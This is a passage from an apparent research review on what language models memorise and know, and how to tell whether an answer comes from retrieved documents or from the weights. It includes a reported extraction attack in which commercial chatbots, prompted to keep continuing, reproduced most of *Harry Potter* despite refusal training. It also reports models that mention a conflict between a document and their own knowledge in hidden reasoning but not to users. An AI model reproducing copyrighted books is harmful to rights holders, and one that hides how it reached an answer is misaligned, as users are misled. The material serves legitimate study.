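In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers chose 100 at random. The other 100 included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

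For each book, they moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time and computed the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window given the first. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted second half.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the average memorisation rate over random sequences from Books3 was about 0.6%. AI companies cite such low averages when they tell courts that memorisation is a rare bug. Yet the same model's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%, and it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, was 49.1%. For *Sandman Slim*, whose author is suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model. Most of the 200 books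 had coverage closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than to that of *Harry Potter*.

Coverage also depends on how much of the book the prompt contains. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. For other books, it levelled off well short of the whole text.

The study had two controls. The first was Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced text from only four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it could have learned from many other sources. The second control used four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended. The researchers extracted only copyright notices and well-known quotations from them. In one of these novels, nothing else had a probability above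 one in a quadrillion.

They then tried to extract *Harry Potter* as one continuous text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a search method that tracks several likely continuations at once. Their program added the chapter headings but no other text from the book. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. It is a separate question whether weights that can do this are legally a copy of the book.

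### Whole books in commercial products

Commercial developers train their models to refuse such requests, and often filter the output as well. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked the model to continue, and then kept asking for more without adding any text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were:

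| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% could be far below what its weights hold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of three other books, two of them out of copyright, but most runs recovered 10% or less. Even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words.

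As a control, the researchers used a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it. All four failed at the first step. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* scored zero because it gave the right characters and events in new words, so the model may have stored a good deal about the book without storing its wording.

### Does the prompt supply the text?

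These researchers may have supplied the text in their prompts. If someone gives a chatbot the first line of *Harry Potter* and tells it to repeat the line, it will do so whether or not it has memorised the book. A prompt can also reveal the text less obviously, by summarising a passage in detail, with its events in order and some of its phrases.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose checking extraction results by running exactly the same procedure on similar texts that the model cannot have seen. When they told a version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages, it repeated old and new ones equally well, so its success was no evidence of memorisation. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on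 a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

Ordinary prefixes did better. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, whose text turned out to predate the cut-off.

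The objection therefore applies to short matches and to prompts that leak the answer, but not to the main book results. The models were also given genuine prefixes from the 2025 control books and did not continue them correctly. In the run that regenerated *Harry Potter*, the prompt supplied almost none of the text.

Morris and colleagues raise a more serious version of the objection. In their experiments on web text, once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They concluded that all the remaining successes came from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of the unseen passages may have had near-duplicates in the training data, and that a negative result from one procedure doesn't show that others would fail. A difference in the data helps reconcile the two sets of results. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed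 every duplicate, while a popular novel appears in a real corpus many times, in whole or in part.

The matched comparison also shows that a model can store much more of a book than can practically be extracted. The researchers found the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in a recent Dan Brown novel it had not seen. Passages covering 68.5% of Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* scored above that level, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages that count as memorised have probabilities so low that a computer making a thousand attempts a second would probably need longer than the age of the universe to produce them. The 68.5% figure is less certain than the 12.3%, because it depends on how closely the model's predictions for one later novel match what it would have predicted for *The Da Vinci Code* without memorising any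 of it.

### Why a model stores some texts and not others

Repetition is the best-supported cause of memorization. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training corpora of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They chose at random which texts to insert and how many times, from once to 256. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from that of predictability, which ordinary data cannot do because a sentence that appears often on the web may also be easy to predict.

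Researchers found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training corpus. A model more easily memorises a password that appears once in 100 billion tokens than one that appears once in 500 billion. They also inserted the texts at different stages of training in six further models, and found that a model could forget a text it stopped encountering.

Unless test sentences are inserted into the training data at random, good prose can easily be mistaken for memorisation. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares sentences from books with copies that differ by one word. Models of every size tested assigned the original a higher probability in at least 92% of pairs. But Jane Austen's "Quite a week" is better English than "rather a week", and a model could assign it a higher probability without having seen the sentence. For sentences with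 fewer than about a thousand copies in the corpus, the comparison mostly measured word choice.

Repetition helps to explain the pattern in the book study. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. But repetition doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B are about as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but their coverage of *The Alchemist* was 3.9% and 5.8%, compared with Llama's 49.1%. Developers choose what to train on, how often to repeat it and how thoroughly to remove duplicates, and they rarely publish the details.

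Larger models generally memorise more, as expected if capacity grows with the number of weights. Llama 3.1 70B had stored most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the 8-billion-weight version had only portions. Individual books can be exceptions. Counting only endings with a probability of at least 50%, the much smaller Pythia 12B covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

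Rarity can either reduce or increase how much a model stores about a text. A model has fewer chances to learn something that seldom appears in training, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much per weight after 100 exposures as after 1,000. But an unusual text also contains more to memorise. General knowledge of English is enough to predict most of a cliché, so few bits are left to store. That knowledge doesn't help predict a random password of eight lower-case letters, which takes about 38 bits to store. The password also causes a larger loss each time it appears in training, so each exposure tends to change the weights more.

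## What does a model know that it cannot recite, or store that it cannot use?

The book experiments tested whether a model could reproduce a text's exact words. Knowledge of a fact is harder to test, because a model may answer a question about it correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. A correct answer also doesn't show that the fact was in the training corpus, since models can sometimes infer facts that no training document states.

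### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure what a model stores but doesn't express, which they call hidden knowledge. They take right and wrong answers to a question q, give each a score S using information from the model, and count how often a right answer a outscores a wrong one ã:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

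Ω is the set of all pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer. The bracket is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building stands, the right answers are "New York" and "NYC", and the wrong ones are Boston, Chicago and Philadelphia. That makes six pairs. If "NYC" scores below Chicago but the right answer scores higher in the other five pairs, K is 5/6.

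An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external score.

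The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 closed-book questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer by hand if it hadn't come up. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was right. This score measured 40% more knowledge on average than the external scores, with a gap of 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama.

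For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the model never generated the true answer but the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. Someone who tested the model only by asking, even a thousand times per question, would conclude that it didn't have those facts.

The classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, so it couldn't have learned the test answers from them. It might have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like, which could account for part of the gap. Ranking is also easier than recall, just as a person who can't remember an author's name may still pick it from a list.

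### Marking the answers

Sometimes a model gives the right answer but a strict test marks it wrong. For example, a model asked who owns a Paris metro station might name the RATP Group, which wouldn't match an answer key that gives the company's full name. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, avoided this problem by making models choose from a list. For each question, their program listed every answer that a database held for that type of question, and let the model generate only tokens that continued a name on the list.

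On 19,137 questions, this raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0% without changing its weights. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. With the list, the 8-billion-weight version scored 33.0%, slightly more than the 70-billion-weight version without it.

Part of the gain comes from better marking, but the list can also help the model. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble" without the list and "Tuckahoe marble" with it. The second answer matched the answer key, but the model may have known only that the arch was marble and found "Tuckahoe" on the list.

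In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tests after reading the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model also correctly answers four further questions, which ask about the fact in both directions and in different words. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without generating intermediate text ("thinking") before the answer.

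Some of that gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two tests for 99% of the facts but all four questions for only 66%, close to the reported figures, even though all six tests are equally hard in this example. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. The same effect may also exaggerate the finding that obscure facts are almost as well encoded as famous ones but much harder to recall.

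### Facts that work in one direction

Better evidence comes from comparing questions of the same form. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse." GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of reverse questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" A likely reason is that training on a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name teaches the model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers.

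Many researchers took this to mean that the model had never learned the reverse fact. Calderon and colleagues found that newer models still do worse on reverse questions, but not when the question offers four possible answers. They conclude that the models have the fact but cannot recall it. Another possibility is that a model given four bands could check whether each one played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, which needs only the forward link from Oasis to the club. The model may therefore lack a stored link from the club to the band. Either way, its failure to answer the reverse question doesn't show that it lacks the fact.

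### Why thinking helps with simple facts

The example of 112 raised the problem of how much working a tester should allow. The amount matters even for facts that need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three models that can answer with or without thinking first, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Thinking increased the share of questions with at least one right answer, in some cases nearly doubling it, even though about 90% of the questions in one of the two sets asked for a single fact.

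Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised the accuracy of single answers from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation that more tokens allow. The benefit stopped growing beyond a certain length, about 2,000 tokens on one set, and never matched that of real thinking.

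The rest of the benefit came largely from related facts that the model mentioned while thinking. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the remaining list into the context with thinking turned off, which recovered most of the improvement. But the model can also invent facts while it thinks, and when it did, the final answer was more often wrong.

Models may not make the best use of thinking by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by about one percentage point. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved the models' access to stored knowledge.

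### The same fact in different tasks

A database gives the same answer however someone queries it, because every query reads the same entry. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests whether language models work this way. It uses two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, because their developers publish copies saved during training. It tests 230 facts, such as countries' capitals and companies' home cities, in six tasks, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments.

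If all the tasks draw on one store, a fact that the model can use in one task should be available in any other task it has learned to do. Write E(f,t) for the first saved copy that reliably gets fact f right in task t, E(f,t̄) for the first that gets it right in any other task, and E(t) for the first that gets at least a quarter of all the facts right in task t. The prediction is then

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(t)\big)$$

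The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and task in the smaller model, and for 50.3% in the larger one. These rates depend on what counts as success. A model that gets only a quarter of the facts right in a task may still be poor at that task. Under a stricter threshold, the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%.

A second test partly answers this objection. If the only differences were that some facts were better learned and some tasks were easier, adding a score for the fact to a score for the task would predict the model's performance on each combination. In the final version of the smaller model, 23% of the variation in performance came from particular pairings of fact and task, which the sum cannot explain.

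Elhelo and colleagues also looked for components that serve one fact in one task. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, they found small sets of components that the model needed to give a country's official language in a particular task. Switching off a set reduced accuracy on that combination of fact and task by 29–89%, but changed the results for the same fact in other tasks, and for other facts in the same task, by at most 8%. The search favored sets that affected only one combination, so it would have missed any components that several tasks share. It therefore shows that each combination has some components of its own, but these could all still draw on a common store.

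### From a question to an answer inside the network

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. It keeps a hidden state for each token, and each layer updates that state by bringing in information from earlier tokens and then transforming the result in a feed-forward layer. Earlier studies found that feed-forward layers behave somewhat like an associative memory, in which a cue such as a country's name brings up related information. Researchers could change particular facts by editing these feed-forward layers, without retraining the model.

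In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model gets from a question to the right fact, using questions such as which continent Kenya is in. In Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, they compared the hidden states for Kenya and China at the end of the question. They separated the part of the difference that reflects which country the question names from the part that reflects the continent. They then reversed the country part, making the state for Kenya resemble the one for China in that respect.

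At some depths, this changed both the continent information in later layers and the final answer. The change took effect while the continent information was still forming, which suggests that the first part helps direct the search for the fact. In a related test with two countries in each question, the answer depended less on the request in later layers but still depended on the content.

The sequence varies between models. In Gemma the two stages partly overlapped, and in Llama the researchers found no sustained range of layers where changing the request had this effect. Facts about continents are also among the best known. If rarer facts follow a similar path, a model could fail because the question didn't lead it to retrieve the stored fact, or because it retrieved the fact but another answer then outweighed it.

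### Conclusions that no document states

In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city, identified only by a code. No training document named the city. Afterwards a model could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out its reasoning or having the distances in its context. In another experiment, a model trained on the outcomes of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns, but the experiments showed that a model can sometimes infer a fact from the remaining hints even when every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training data.

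*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of grammar in which researchers removed a construction from the training text and tested whether the model learned it anyway. In one, they removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", and the models still came to accept them because of related constructions in the remaining text. In another study, which had the opposite result, researchers added invented words to the text. The models learned to use a word in ways the text showed directly, but not in ways they had to infer from other sentences.

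Whether the same happens with ordinary facts is less clear. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) found that models recalled some facts even when the researchers could match no training text that mentioned the two things together. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Christoph and Ploner's team explain this partly by transfer from related facts and partly by the model's tendency to favour some answers. For example, a model asked for the native language of someone called Pierre would probably be right to say French, even if it had never encountered him. That answer would be a guess based on his name, which hardly counts as knowledge of him.

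### Training again without the documents

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a set of documents is to train it without them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for short stretches early in the training of two OLMo 2 models. They picked facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, that a model had first learned at the end of a stretch. They then replaced the relevant documents and repeated that stretch of training.

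Replacing every training document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, made the models learn fewer of these facts. But accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17% and 44% of all documents, stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

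The models may have inferred the missing facts by connecting documents about Paris with documents about France, a possibility that Nadkarni and colleagues mention but did not test. The models may also have seen the facts stated outright, either in earlier training, which the researchers did not alter, or in documents that the search for exact names missed.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, changed the text for the whole of training. They trained small models after replacing the names of people, places, organisations and the like with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label throughout a document but not from one document to the next, so a model could follow a story without learning whom it was about. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the closed-book results were:

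| Training text | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34.1% |
| Half of the detected names replaced | 20.9% |
| Three quarters replaced | 9.0% |
| All replaced | 2.9% |
| Random tokens masked instead, at the same rate | 28.7% |
| Ordinary text, then further training with all detected names replaced | 28.5% |

The names in the questions were normally replaced too, which would make most questions unanswerable for anyone. But accuracy was also 2.9% when the questions kept the real names. Nearly all accuracy was lost even though the software missed 10–13% of the names and was designed to leave dates and numbers in the text.

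The models lacked knowledge of particular people, places and things, which apparently depends on the same name appearing in many documents. But they did better than the ordinary models on tests of everyday reasoning when the relevant information was in the context. As the last row of the table shows, replacing the names after a model was finished left most of the recall intact, which is a reason for caution about claims that facts have been removed from a finished model.

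### What a search of the corpus can show

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how often a model can answer a question when its training corpus contains the answer. They searched the 97 million documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models, for answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. A program then checked that each passage answered the question and didn't just contain the right words. The corpus contained answers to 66.2% of the questions, but even the best model, with 2.2 billion weights, got only about 25% of those right in a closed-book test.

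Larger models would do better. Not every failure was one of memory, since the same model still answered only about half the questions correctly when the relevant training passage was in its context. Repetition helped, as it does with memorising text. For the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

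When the search found no answer in the corpus, the models almost always failed. One with 1.9 billion weights got 0.8% of those questions right. So if a fairly obscure fact seems to be missing from the corpus, a small model probably can't answer a question about it. Larger models can infer more, though, and the search can miss answers that are in the corpus.

A text search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, will miss passages that call them "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled about 400 million mentions of people, places and other things in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones. For 66–80% of the subjects they tested, searching by these labels worked better than searching for text. Models they trained on the labelled corpus forgot some facts after learning them, even facts that appeared often. A document's presence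 in the corpus therefore doesn't show that the finished model still has what it learned there.

One failed question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. A tester would have to vary the wording, direction and task, allow the model to think, sample many answers and mark them generously. Even then, some facts may show up only in the hidden states, which outsiders can't inspect in most commercial models. Showing that a model can supply a fact is much easier, because one correct closed-book answer is usually enough, as long as the answer is hard to guess and the question doesn't give it away.

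## Did the answer come from the retrieved documents or from the weights?

When a model is given a document that states a fact, its ability to answer correctly without the document doesn't show which source it used. Researchers investigate such cases by giving the model text that contradicts its closed-book answer, reading its hidden states, changing those states, and removing documents to see whether the answer changes. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence about where a particular answer came from.

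### Documents that contradict the model

The simplest experiment is to take a question that the model answers correctly without documents and ask it again with a document that gives a different answer. If the model switches to the document's answer, that answer came from the document, because the model probably wouldn't have produced it otherwise.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, ran a large version of this test with 3,629 questions about dated events. For each question, a Google model wrote a news-style passage supporting a false answer. The basic instructions told the tested models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to settle conflicts with the answer they believed correct. A second set of instructions told them to check whether the passage was reliable, and then to answer from it or decline. The models gave the false answer at these rates:

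| Model | Events after training cut-off, basic instructions | Events before cut-off, basic instructions | Events before cut-off, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 82.1% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 79.9% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 80.8% | 86.8% |

The models could rarely answer questions about the later events correctly closed-book, so they usually had little knowledge for the passage to override. For the earlier events, GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of the questions closed-book, yet it still gave the false answer in more than 40% of cases.

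The instruction to check made the models more likely to accept false claims about earlier events because it also told them to give the passage priority over their own knowledge. Lai and Huang tested the two parts of the instruction separately on the 902 most recent questions. Giving the passage priority raised the rate of false answers, and adding the check lowered it again. When they instead warned the models about misleading passages and told them to put their own knowledge first, the models recovered at least 82% of the correct answers about earlier events that had been lost under the checking instruction.

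The strength of the stored fact also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes how often a fact appeared in the training text from how consistently the text stated it. The text may have mentioned a country's prime minister thousands of times, for example, but given several different names. Depending on the subject, either frequency or consistency can better predict whether a model keeps its stored answer when a document contradicts it.

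*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models are also more likely to resist implausible documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five recent models, including GPT-5.4, which mostly rejected the openly absurd claims in an older test set. But when a document gave a believable wrong answer to a professional-level question in psychology, economics or health, the models usually followed it, even though every model could answer the same questions without the document.

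Only about a third of the responses in that experiment mentioned the conflict. For Gemini and two open-weight models, it came up much more often in the reasoning, which many products hide, than in the explanation meant for the user. Users therefore can't count on being told when a document has overridden the answer from a model's weights. Favouring the weights wouldn't always help either. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the tested models' closed-book answers about drug dosages were wrong more than half the time.

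Conflict tests show whether a model answers from the retrieved documents or from its weights when the two disagree. In ordinary use they often agree, and a model that follows the documents in a conflict might still answer from its weights when there is none.

### Reading the source from hidden states

Classifiers that read hidden states, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge, are called probes. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues trained probes on conflicts between the prompt and what a model had learned in training. They gave the model a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and then asked about the same fact. The probe correctly predicted whether the model would follow the statement or its training about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But because every example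 was a conflict, the probe may have learned only how models settle conflicts.

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time. They picked out names in Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to get it from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 labelled examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

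Their main probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states $h_\ell$ from all the layers and turns it into a probability that the answer came from the weights:

$$p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big)$$

The values of α, w and b are learned during training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Applied to the states at the last token of the name, this probe reached F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96, averaged over the two possible sources. A slightly more complex probe did about as well. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording of the passages revealed the source in some cases but far from all.

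The probe also worked on two other datasets without further training. It was right for at least 94% of questions from SQuAD, where the passage contained the answer and the model couldn't give it unaided, and at least 96% of questions from WebQuestions, which come without a passage. But a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would pass both tests. To rule that out, Boer and colleagues paired questions the models could answer unaided with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights.

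The probes did worse when the irrelevant passage contained the words of the answer. The main probe's score fell to 0.724 and the more complex one's to 0.541, close to guessing. The probes therefore seem to respond partly to whether the answer has appeared in the context, regardless of whether the model used it. However, some of these randomly chosen passages may have been relevant, since nobody checked.

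This weakens Boer and colleagues' most interesting result. When the answer could have come from either the passage or the weights, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, which they take to mean that models rely on the context by default. They may be right, but nobody knows the true source of those answers, and a probe that reacts to the name's presence would give a similar figure.

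Probes are also hard to use outside the laboratory. Each model needs its own probe, the user needs access to the hidden states, and the method works poorly on answers that don't centre on a single name.

### Changing the internal states

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. A stronger experiment changes a hidden state and observes whether the answer changes too. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, did this with Atlas, a question-answering model whose developers trained it together with its search component. They first showed how sensitive Atlas is to wording by asking for the capital of Sweden with different sentences in its context:

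| Claim in the context | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan is the capital, and has been since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan has been famous in Sweden since 1634 (no mention of a capital) | Milan | 0.98 |

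To find out which states cause such answers, they used questions that Atlas could answer with or without a document. They replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one of the same type and measured how far Atlas leaned towards the wrong one:

$$Y = \ln \frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})}$$

They then ran Atlas on the original document but copied in one group of hidden states from the run with the altered document. The resulting change in Y is the indirect effect of those states. Suppose Y is −3 with the Stockholm document and 3 with the Milan document. If copying in the states for the word "Milan" moves Y from −3 to 1, their indirect effect is 4, out of a total change of 6.

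When Atlas copied from a document, the states for the answer's tokens had by far the largest effect. In another experiment, Farahani and Johansson added noise to the words for the subject and the relation, such as "Sweden" and "capital", and then restored individual states. Early layers relied mostly on these words, and later layers relied more on the answer. The researchers conclude that Atlas first judges whether the document is relevant and then copies from it. The relevance check can be crude, judging by the last row of the table.

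Most of these experiments used short artificial sentences, though documents that Atlas had retrieved itself gave similar results. Atlas learned during training to cope with documents of mixed quality, so a general chatbot given documents in its prompt may handle them differently.

### Removing parts of the context

Removal tests use the actual documents behind a particular answer. The obvious procedure is to delete one sentence at a time and see how much less likely the answer becomes, but that takes a separate run for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite* (2024), reduce the number of runs by deleting many sentences at once:

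1. Divide the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a random selection by keeping or dropping each source with equal probability. Record it as a list v, with 1 for each source kept and 0 for each one dropped.
3. Give the model only the sources kept, and compute the probability p that it would produce the original answer. It doesn't need to write a new one.
4. Convert p to ln(p/(1−p)), called the logit, which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
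5. Repeat this for n selections, 32 in the cheapest version.
6. Find the scores $w_i$ and constant b that best predict the logits $g_j$ from the selections $v_j$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The last term is a penalty that pushes small scores to exactly zero. It suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. It also explains how 32 runs could be enough for one context of 98 sentences.

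Suppose a support chatbot says that a kettle has a three-year warranty, and its context contained three sentences. A gives the length of the warranty, B says that the warranty starts on delivery, and C gives the kettle's weight. The model produces the answer with these probabilities, whether or not C is present:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "three years" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95.3% | 3 |
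| A | 88.1% | 2 |
| B | 11.9% | −2 |
| Neither | 4.7% | −3 |

Adding A always raises the logit by 5, and adding B always raises it by 1. If we use each of the eight possible selections once and set λ to 0.2, the penalty reduces each effect by 0.4. A scores 4.6, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0, so the answer came mainly from A.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Even with only 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of the answer. One alternative used the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, and worked nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other. When a document contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than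 95% of the time.

The method takes about 32 times as much computing as writing the answer, although the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. It can also miss indirect support. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the document may hardly affect it.

### When the weights and the document agree

Now suppose the model also learned the kettle's warranty in training. The probability that it answers "three years" is 99.0% with sentence A in the context and 98.8% without it. The logit changes by only 0.18, less than the penalty subtracts, so A scores zero even though the model may have copied the answer from it. *ContextCite* acknowledges this limitation, and also that the method may fail when several sources contain the same information.

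Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of repetition inside documents. They gave four models six-page extracts in which a fact appeared more than once, then covered the copy at the location listed by a benchmark. The models still gave between 76% and 94% of their original correct answers. When the researchers covered every copy they had found, the models still gave 20–53%, in some cases because the answer was visible in a chart or logo. Each model's result is based on only 25 to 32 answers, but the drop was large in all four.

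They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. The listed location received about a third of the score it would get if the fact were stated only once. All the copies together received about as much as a single location normally does, so the method divided the credit among them. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, covering one copy or all of them can't show which copy the model read.

If a document contains the answer twice, a researcher can remove both copies, but it is harder to remove the copy in the model's weights. Retraining the model without the relevant texts would remove it, but that would be very expensive, and the new model might handle documents differently.

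Whether the document or the weights count as the source in this case depends on whether a source must be necessary for the answer or only sufficient. Neither was necessary, because the model would have given the same answer without it, but both may have been sufficient. A closed-book test can show whether the weights were. To test the document, a researcher could change "three years" to "five years" in it and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

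Someone who wants to share out credit can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. *MaxShapley* (2025) applies it to search results by averaging how much each source adds when the sources arrive in a random order. Let U be 1 if the available sources are enough for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and write D for the document and W for the weights' knowledge of the warranty. The document's share is then

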